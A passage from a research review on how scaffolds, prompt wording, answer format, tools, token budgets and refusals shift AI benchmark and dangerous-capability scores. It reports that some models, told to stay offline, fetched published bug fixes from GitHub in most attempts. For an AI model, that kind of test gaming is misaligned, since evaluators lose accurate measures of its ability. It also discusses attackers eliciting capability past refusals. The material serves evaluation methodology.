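| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |

The fault began when Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own software development kit could not read. It spoiled 314 runs, all with Anthropic models in the two scaffolds that use a plan. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus 4.7 shrinks from 28 points to 14. The 28-point figure assumes the spoiled runs would have gone as well as the rest. If all of them had succeeded, the gap would have been 31 points, so 14 is the cautious estimate and 28 is a plausible one.

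ReAct differed from the other two scaffolds in its tools as well as its loop. Starace ran it with the benchmark's default tools, which included an interactive web browser but no text editor, whereas the other two had a search tool and an editor. The cleaner comparison is between the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. With planner-actor-rater, Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point higher and Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points higher, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor.

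Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Anthropic models, this held on the easier questions, where the widest gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the widest gap. Evaluators therefore can't count on scaffold dependence disappearing as models improve.

Public leaderboards show gaps of a similar size. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, and could identify a single model for 61 of 134 entries. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between best and worst results was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of almost 30 points. Five combinations of model and scaffold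 had more than one entry, and the median range within those combinations was only 5.4 points.

The contrast between 15.6 and 5.4 suggests that scaffolds matter well beyond chance, but these entries don't come from a designed experiment. Teams put in different amounts of work, and a range across nine entries will tend to be wider than a range across two even if all the scaffolds are equally good. The repeats also aren't true reruns, because a scaffold can change between submissions under the same name. Three entries for EPAM AI Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

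### The rerun as a yardstick

The same AI system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next because models produce text with some randomness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified gave scores up to 6 points apart. A 5-point gap between two scaffolds may therefore be due to chance. To find out, an evaluator needs to rerun the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks.

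Liu and Han built their study around reruns. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three scaffolds that programmers use. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with tools for reading, searching and editing files. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line and doesn't shorten a long history. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted 447 others.

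On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed the result on 26%. Overall scores moved less, because some tasks went from fail to pass while others went from pass to fail.

They also checked whether each scaffold reliably did better on particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which two scaffolds got different results on a task in both the first and second runs. The same scaffold did better both times in 5 cases, and the better scaffold changed in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

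The results on the larger task set were also close, with one clear exception. Where the table shows two figures, the second is from a rerun.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

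The twelve comparisons cover three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models. In eight of them, the whole 90% confidence interval for the score difference lay within 5 points of zero, so the data exclude a larger effect with reasonable confidence. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

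The exception in the table is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits this explanation but could be chance.

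With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode did better than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. It solved 27 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead was 14 percentage points (90% interval 7 to 23). On the larger set of tasks, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

Even a large test can mislead an evaluator into reporting a scaffold effect if they run it only once. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference on its own. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

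#### Why 45 tasks cannot establish an 8-point difference

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once in each of two scaffolds on 45 tasks, and one scaffold scores about 8 points higher, a lead of roughly four tasks. Only the tasks that the model passes in one scaffold and fails in the other are evidence of which scaffold is better. At the 13% rate that Liu and Han found, there would be about six of these.

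If the scaffolds are equally good, each of the six tasks is as likely to favour one as the other. A four-task lead means that they split five to one. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

(1 + 6 + 6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64, or about 22%.

A rerun with nothing changed would produce a lead of this size about one time in five. Even if only four tasks differed and all four favoured the same scaffold, the chance would be 2/2⁴, or 12.5%, still well above the usual 5% standard. To meet that standard, the evaluator would need at least six tasks to differ, all favouring the same scaffold, which is a gap of 13 points.

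The 8-point difference could still be real, since a test this small often misses true differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the evaluator would detect one of about 5 points four times out of five. CyBench, the cybersecurity test described earlier, has 40 tasks.

### A small share of the variance

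In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised the benchmark on which Opus 4.5 had scored from 45.9% to 55.4%. They also ran three open-weight models in the coding scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Each system had one counted attempt at each of 642 tasks, 51 of which form a harder subset.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Hard tasks solved, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
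| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43, 44, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 29, 21, 32 |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in passes and failures, and the model explained 2.7%. The difficulty of the individual task explained 32%, and most of the rest was unexplained variation between runs.

Average scores were 92.2% with Pi, 94.3% with mini-SWE-agent and 95.2% with OpenCode. A 3-point difference can easily determine whether a model crosses a cutoff, even though the scaffold accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. The model's share is also tiny, although the best and worst models were 8.5 points apart on average. Both shares are small because results on single tasks vary so much.

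Inkling's scores also differed more between scaffolds than the averages show. It scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode and solved 21 hard tasks instead of 32. The other two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could barely raise their scores. Because the models were so similar and the test was so easy for two of them, the study gives a poor estimate of how much a scaffold matters on tasks that a model can only sometimes solve.

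### Commercial scaffolds and METR's own

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop, while in Triframe some copies of the model propose several actions and others choose among them. Sceptics suspected that METR was underestimating the models because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, than METR has put into these two.

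METR found no clear sign that the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex outperform ReAct and Triframe. It repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything Codex did worse.

One reason may be that Claude Code and Codex are designed for a user who can reply. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering further help, although no user was present. METR also seems to have used a favourable scaffold of its own for each model, since preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and the data support nothing stronger than METR's conclusion that the gap is probably not huge.

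### Why the results disagree

Rerun noise explains some of the reported gaps, mainly those from small tests. Liu and Han cite a comparison that ran three production scaffolds once each on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points. Reruns alone could produce nearly all of that. Noise cannot explain the widest gap in Starace's study. With Opus 4.7, the advantage of planner-actor-rater over ReAct has a 95% interval of 6 to 22 points, even with the spoiled runs counted as wrong.

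Other gaps arise because a scaffold does not work properly with the benchmark. The most extreme case that Liu and Han cite is a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the test) and 73.4% with a full one. Smaller faults are common. METR had to rescore some answers because the scoring code had rejected them over a stray space or line break. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 13 attempts failed because two scaffolds used a different version of a JavaScript program than the grader did. These faults lower a score for reasons unrelated to the model. A determined attacker would fix them, so an evaluator who sees a large gap should first check the transcripts for such faults, as METR did.

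Commercial scaffolds don't seem to do much better than simple ones. mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, and METR's simple loop both did about as well as Claude Code. All three let the model use a command line freely and see each result before it decides on the next step. Starace's planner-then-executor is more restrictive, because the model has to write its plan before it has looked at anything. Haiku 4.5 scored less than half as much with it as with planner-actor-rater. Poor plans may be the reason, although Starace did not test that.

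A scaffold can also do so much of a task itself that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which a system has to download trade records from an unreliable source. The original scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. Two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. When the researchers handed these decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 97.4% down to zero. Both changes were necessary to reveal the differences. Comparing models in a scaffold like the original one would therefore suggest that the choice of model is unimportant.

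The effect of the scaffold also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares how the same models rank under different scaffolds. The rankings agreed well on CORE-Bench Hard, where systems reproduce results from research code, but poorly on a set of web-browsing tasks, though the web-browsing estimate is very uncertain. This difference between tasks may help explain why Starace found larger effects than Liu and Han. GAIA questions often require the web, and a browser gives the model quite different access to it than a search tool does. In the coding tests, every scaffold had a command line, which is enough for most of the work.

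Model generation does not seem to explain the rest. The leaderboard entries date from 2023 to 2025, and older models may have needed more help, but Starace's widest gap was for Opus 4.7, which is newer than the Opus 4.5 that METR tested. Reasoning settings are a possible cause. Starace left reasoning off to save money, while Liu and Han normally left it on, and a scaffold that makes the model plan or check its work could partly replace that reasoning.

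Liu and Han checked this directly once, on the 45 hard tasks. Turning reasoning off lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it slightly in the other two scaffolds. With so few tasks, this difference could also be noise.

#### Effects that depend on the model

The best-supported explanation is a model-by-scaffold interaction, meaning that the size or direction of the scaffold's effect depends on the model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool use, provides the clearest evidence from repeated runs. It compares Inspect, a general evaluation framework, with scaffolds associated with particular model families on 570 cases. Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher in their family's scaffold, but a GLM model scored higher in Inspect. For every model, the same scaffold scored higher in all three repetitions, and scores typically varied by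 less than 1 point between repetitions.

Other studies also suggest that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Starace fitted a statistical model and rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally. On the public leaderboard, Liu and colleagues found that six of nine interactions between scaffold and model remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The ranking of two scaffolds, Agentless and EPAM AI Run, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the interaction explained slightly more of the variance than the scaffold alone.

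When a scaffold's effect depends on the model, its average effect can be small even though its effects on individual models are large. A scaffold that adds 10 points to one model's score and takes 10 from another's has an average effect of zero. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points when averaged over seven models, but the differences for single models ran from 14 points in one direction to 9 in the other. Many of those differences were noise, but the 14-point lead held up over two runs.

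The large and small results therefore differ partly because they measure different things. Starace's headline figure is the widest gap found in any model, while Liu and Han's is closer to the typical difference. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on the harder GAIA questions would fit among Liu and Han's results, and their 14-point exception would fit among Starace's.

An evaluator making a threshold decision cannot apply one model's correction to another. An evaluator who knew only that OpenCode had lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 9 points might have added 9 points to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score in OpenCode. On the hard tasks, that would have raised a score that was already the best of the three.

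### Cybersecurity, AI research and biology

Few controlled comparisons cover the capabilities named in safety policies. The most direct one in cybersecurity comes from *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* by Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), who ran the mid-range model alias2-mini on 33 CyBench exercises, once in each of five scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Exercises solved | Total cost |
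|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (adapted) | 15 of 33 | $5,122 |
| Codex (adapted) | 15 of 33 | $1,713 |
| GCAI | 10 of 33 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe (adapted) | 10 of 33 | $970 |
| CAI | 7 of 33 | $727 |

The best and worst scaffolds scored 24 points apart. The researchers did not rerun any single scaffold, so it helps to compare which exercises each one solved. Excluding Mistral Vibe, which they tested separately, the scaffolds solved 17 different exercises between them, two of which only GCAI solved. Claude Code and Codex must therefore have solved the same 15, which must include all 7 that CAI solved.

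Claude Code solved eight exercises that CAI did not, and CAI solved none that Claude Code missed. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Between Claude Code and GCAI, the split is seven to two, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

The gap between Claude Code and CAI is probably real, but scaffold design may not explain it. CAI stopped each attempt at $10 or 100 turns, while Claude Code had no such limits and cost seven times as much overall. Most of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the result. They mainly argue for their own software, which combines several scaffolds and solved 19 exercises.

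*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by a group of government AI institutes, changed parts of a scaffold rather than replacing all of it. It tested two unnamed models on CyBench and on Intercode, another set of hacking exercises. Most changes had no substantial effect. Removing the command-line tool lowered Model E's success rate more than Model F's, which is another interaction between model and scaffold. Both models often worked around the loss, for example by running commands from inside a Python program. On CyBench, however, both models solved only about a tenth of the exercises or fewer to begin with, so a harmful change could not lower their scores much.

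For AI research, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the same model worked differently depending on its scaffold on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published results. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from looking at charts. In CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark, the shares were 21% and 31%. With the best scaffold chosen separately for each task, both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 solved every task.

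That 100% doesn't prove that the scaffolds have different strengths. Choosing the best result for each task also raises the score when all the runs come from a single scaffold, as in the earlier example of three attempts. The same problem affects an older coding result in *ReCreate* (2026), where five scaffolds running GPT-4o solved 184 of 300 tasks between them and the best one alone solved 147. A fair comparison would also give the best scaffold five runs. Liu and Han's finding that scaffolds rarely win the same tasks twice suggests that repeated runs could account for much of the gain.

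*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also finds that the same model performs very differently with different scaffolds on tasks that involve building machine-learning systems. These tasks are closer than ordinary bug fixes to the automated AI research that developers worry about.

There is even less evidence in biology. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) runs 16 combinations of model and scaffold three times each on tasks such as identifying pathogens from genetic data. It treats model and scaffold as separate factors because the same model "behaves very differently" across scaffolds, in both capability and refusals. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of biological data analysis, does not compare models on their own because the scaffold influences the results so heavily. Both deal with data analysis, and neither tests how much a model helps a novice in a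 laboratory, which is what OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about.

#### What the coding results can tell an evaluator

The coding studies are still relevant to dangerous capabilities, since breaking into software and doing AI research both involve writing code, running it and responding to the output. They suggest that an evaluator who uses a working scaffold with a command line will usually get a score close to what another general scaffold would give. There are exceptions, which nobody has learned to predict from the model's name, size or general ability. The only way to find them is to run the model in more than one scaffold and repeat the runs in each.

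The size of the effect may not carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities. Many of the coding comparisons used tasks that the models mostly solve, whereas a test for a severe capability often begins with tasks that they mostly fail. Models also rarely refuse to fix an ordinary bug, but a scaffold's instructions could make a model more or less willing to help with a virus or a cyberattack. And none of these studies compares scaffolds on a task close to the scale of Astra's browser attack, which took 41 hours and used up to 64 subagents. A scaffold that keeps good notes might help far more over two days than in a 50-minute coding task.

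Even where the coding results do carry over, the average effect is not the right basis for ruling out a capability, because gains on some models cancel losses on others. Attackers can try several scaffolds on the model they have and keep whichever works best. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard coding tasks, they would have chosen OpenCode and gained 14 points over mini-SWE-agent, although the average difference between those two scaffolds was only about 1 point.

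## How much do prompts, tools, answer format and compute change a score?

Switching scaffolds can change the instructions, tools, compute budget and form of the question at once, but researchers have also varied these separately. Some changes let a model show more of the ability being tested, as extra time does in a written exam, so a higher score is a better estimate of that ability. Others change which ability the test measures, as letting students bring the textbook does, so a higher score is an estimate of something else.

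### Answer format

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from early 2026 on four benchmarks of safe behaviour, covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and scored 60,112. The share of safe responses was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% in ReAct, and 75.0% in a scaffold where a second copy of the model criticises the first draft. It fell to 68.6% in a scaffold called map-reduce.

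Map-reduce splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to a separate "worker" call of the same model, and combines the results in a final call. Most of the questions were multiple choice. The final call received the full question with its options, but each worker received only its sub-question. Gringras inspected 150 of these runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of 423 worker prompts. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers hadn't been given.

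Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 questions. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers without a scaffold and 157 in map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-5.2 recovered between 40% and 66%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery. Even so, much of the apparent drop in safety came from the scaffold changing the question.

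In a separate experiment, five models answered the same 220 items in both multiple-choice and open form. The last two rows are controls that do not measure safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
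| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

With the answer format fixed, a scaffold made almost no difference on average. Gringras ran every item both directly and in a version of map-reduce that gave each worker the whole question. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 either way. In open form, they gave 843 directly and 837 in the scaffold. But averages over benchmarks can hide large effects on some questions. In the main study, the scaffold with a critic cut accuracy on BBQ questions with a definite answer from 84.9% to 67.9%.

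The effect of answer format also depended on the model. On sycophancy, switching to open form raised Opus 4.6 from 42.1% to 75.0% but GPT-5.2 only from 57.1% to 60.0%, which reversed their order.

Part of the gap may come from the grading. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another AI model judged the open answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), superficially rewording an AI judge's prompt changed the measured rate of harmful responses by an average of 10.8 points across six models.

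The first three rows of the table measure whether a model behaves well, not whether it could do something dangerous. MMLU is the better guide to capability, and there the effect was reversed. All five models scored 7 to 11 points higher when they were shown answer options. Guessing could explain much of this gap. A model that knows 76.2% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest would score 76.2 + 23.8/4, or about 82%. A few questions also made little sense without their options, and leaving out three of them reduced the gap in the runs without a scaffold from 8.8 points to 6.0.

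The answer format of a capability test partly determines whether it measures a model's ability to recognise an answer or to produce one. WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, is multiple choice. If it behaves like MMLU, its scores overstate what a model could tell a novice, because a novice would not have four candidate answers to give the model. Gringras did not test hazardous knowledge, so the size of any overstatement is unknown.

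### Wording

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change the model's ability, only how well the model shows it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points three of the models they tested lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

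| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Evaluators can avoid typos, so the last row matters most to them. The loss there is negligible for Opus 4.5 but large enough to matter near a cutoff for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and picked the worst score, which partly reflects chance. Both commercial models date from 2025, and older models could be far more fragile. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites an experiment in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

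Rewording a single instruction can still change whether newer models follow it. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) tests different wordings of an instruction that tells agents which of their inherited notes to check. Claude Opus 5 followed the original wording in all 40 attempts but one rewording in only 7. Claude Fable 5 followed that rewording every time, but it followed a second rewording in only 5 attempts, compared with 37 for the original. Opus 5 had no trouble with the second rewording, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed every version. The experiment measures obedience to one instruction and provides little evidence about average scores, but a sentence like this in a scaffold's standing instructions could affect every task in a test.

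The scaffold can also affect how robust a model is to superficial changes in a task. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) rewrote the code around programming tasks without changing the code's behavior. On SWE-bench Verified, a Qwen model was among the most robust of four models with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold but the least robust with OpenCode.

Testing several wordings is an easy precaution. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, poses each of its 30 high-risk scenarios in three wordings. However, these differ only in the wording of three section headings, so agreement between them would not rule out the kind of failure that Opus 5 had.

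### Tools

Liu and Han compared scaffolds without internet access because, in early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). In 152 of those, the models cited the project's reference number for the bug or its repair, and in all but two they went on to edit a file. The Claude models fetched a repair in only 4 of 445 attempts.

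Liu and Han report that the DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of the attempts in which they had fetched the published fix and 71% of those in which they never went online. The two groups of attempts may contain different tasks, so looking up the fix may not account for the whole 25-point difference. Lookups could still have a large effect on a comparison between models. Suppose two models can each fix 71% of bugs unaided and 96% with the published fix. If one looks it up in 71% of attempts and the other in 1%, they score about 89% and 71%, although they are equally good at fixing bugs.

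Liu and Han had relied on the prompt to keep the models offline, but the models used the web to find published fixes, so the benchmark was no longer testing whether they could repair bugs themselves. Liu and Han discarded the scores and blocked network access. This was clearly right for a coding benchmark, since a programmer with a new bug has no published fix to find.

Real attackers have the internet, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), another biosecurity benchmark, includes web search and other tools in what a test of agents should cover. But some lookups can spoil a test, and which ones do depends on the wording of the threshold. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns unknown flaws, and downloading a published attack is no evidence that a system meets that part. The High threshold concerns removing bottlenecks that keep attacks small, and a system that finds published attacks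 and adapts them to thousands of targets may have removed one. In biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools of 2021. A protocol that a novice could easily have found with a search engine that year adds little, but finding and combining twenty obscure protocols might add a lot.

A model tested with web access may get credit for an ability it lacks, but blocking access can hide an ability that an attacker would have. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

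### Compute

A cap on tokens can end a run before the model has finished the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how much such caps understate what models can do in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six models on five benchmarks with larger token budgets than usual. They used one simple scaffold, which summarised the history when it grew too long and allowed repeated submissions. They also used results from two AISI hacking tests: a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and The Last Ones, a simulated attack scored in 32 steps.

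They report a curve rather than one score. For each run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the best score that the system reached and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first got there. The average score of *N* runs at budget *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · **1**(*κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*),

where the last factor is 1 if the run had reached its best score by then and 0 otherwise. One long run thus also gives an estimate for every smaller budget. The curve can never fall, because a system that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one keeps the credit. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks.

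The next table compares the largest budget in common use with the one in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
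| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

Extra compute does not improve scores on every test. The coding tests already had large compute budgets, and on HealthBench a budget several hundred times larger barely raised scores. The FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models.

Unlike on HealthBench, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests and matter more for safety policies. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that systems solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points.

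AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 points. The model would then be far below a 20% cutoff at 2 million tokens and would cross it at about 14 million.

An attacker could easily afford this much compute. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because an evaluator needs many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, counting the cost of failed attempts. That is a sensible way to estimate the cost of an attack, but an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend well beyond that budget.

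#### Why a cap hides most in new models and long tasks

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* roughly estimates that an AI system uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

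A token cap lowers newer models' scores more because they can solve more of these long tasks. For example, suppose three tasks need 1, 5 and 20 million tokens, and an older model can solve only the first at any budget, while a newer one can solve all three. Under a cap of 2 million tokens, both models score one out of three. Raising the cap to 50 million lifts the newer model's score to three out of three and leaves the older model's unchanged.

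Results on individual tasks are consistent with this. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they could analyse task by task, and that the gains on hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks were concentrated among the harder ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The overall curve is smooth because it combines many tasks that become solvable at different token budgets. Several short attempts are therefore a poor substitute for one long one. If a task needs 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million will probably all fail.

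A token cap can also make progress look slower. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate may be an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in an earlier report.

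Newer models also use fewer tokens on many tasks they can solve, which reduces the effect of the cap. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of that suite's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget can barely raise scores that high, so the evaluator needs harder tasks. In March 2025, extra tokens were often useless because models couldn't make use of them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models stopped improving far below their token limit.

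Scores on harder tests may not keep rising with more tokens either. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in models released up to February 2026. But on The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview's average score levelled off below the maximum within 100 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents given 100 million tokens on open-ended problems kept improving in long runs, but more slowly.

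In most of these cases, a larger budget lets the model show more of the same ability, but feedback can change what the score measures. In half of their runs on the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A model that gets an expert question right on its twelfth try, after being told eleven times that it was wrong, has shown that it can search for the answer, but not that it knows it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack works. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to wait for a laboratory result and may not be able to interpret it.

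### Refusals

A model that refuses a task usually gets the same zero as a model that tries and fails. If it refuses a share *r* of the tasks and solves a share *a* of the others, its score is (1 − *r*)*a*. A model that could solve 80% of the tasks but refuses half would score 40%. Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore prefer a variant of the model that seldom refuses, since attackers may get past the refusals.

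Models often refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Gringras found that models without a scaffold wrongly refused 30.9% of safe questions from XSTest and OR-Bench, many of which were chosen because they tend to provoke refusals. Questions about growing a virus for a vaccine could easily provoke refusals too.

Counting the refusals afterwards helps only partly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, answered 63.3% of OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions correctly and refused about 26.7%. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on those it answered, its score would have been 63.3/73.3, or about 86%. To reach the 80% cutoff, it would have needed to get about 63% of the refused questions right. That seems likely, but the questions a model refuses may also be the hardest, in which case the corrected score is too high.

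Evaluators must also recognise refusals, which is difficult in long transcripts because a system may reason about a request for pages before declining it. A simple search for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings.

Outside researchers often have no access to a low-refusal variant. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), a study of how one model might obtain hazardous help from another with safeguards, ran into this problem in biology. The paper explains that filters and refusals block so many requests that the public interface cannot reveal a leading model's raw capability. Filters can stop a request before the model sees it, so a variant trained to refuse less would still score zero on those requests unless the developer also switched the filters off.

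The further training that produces the variant could also damage or improve skills unrelated to refusing. An evaluator can check for this by running both versions on ordinary tasks that neither refuses. If they score about the same on those tasks, refusals are the most likely reason for a gap on the dangerous ones.

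## What does measurement invariance require of a threshold test?

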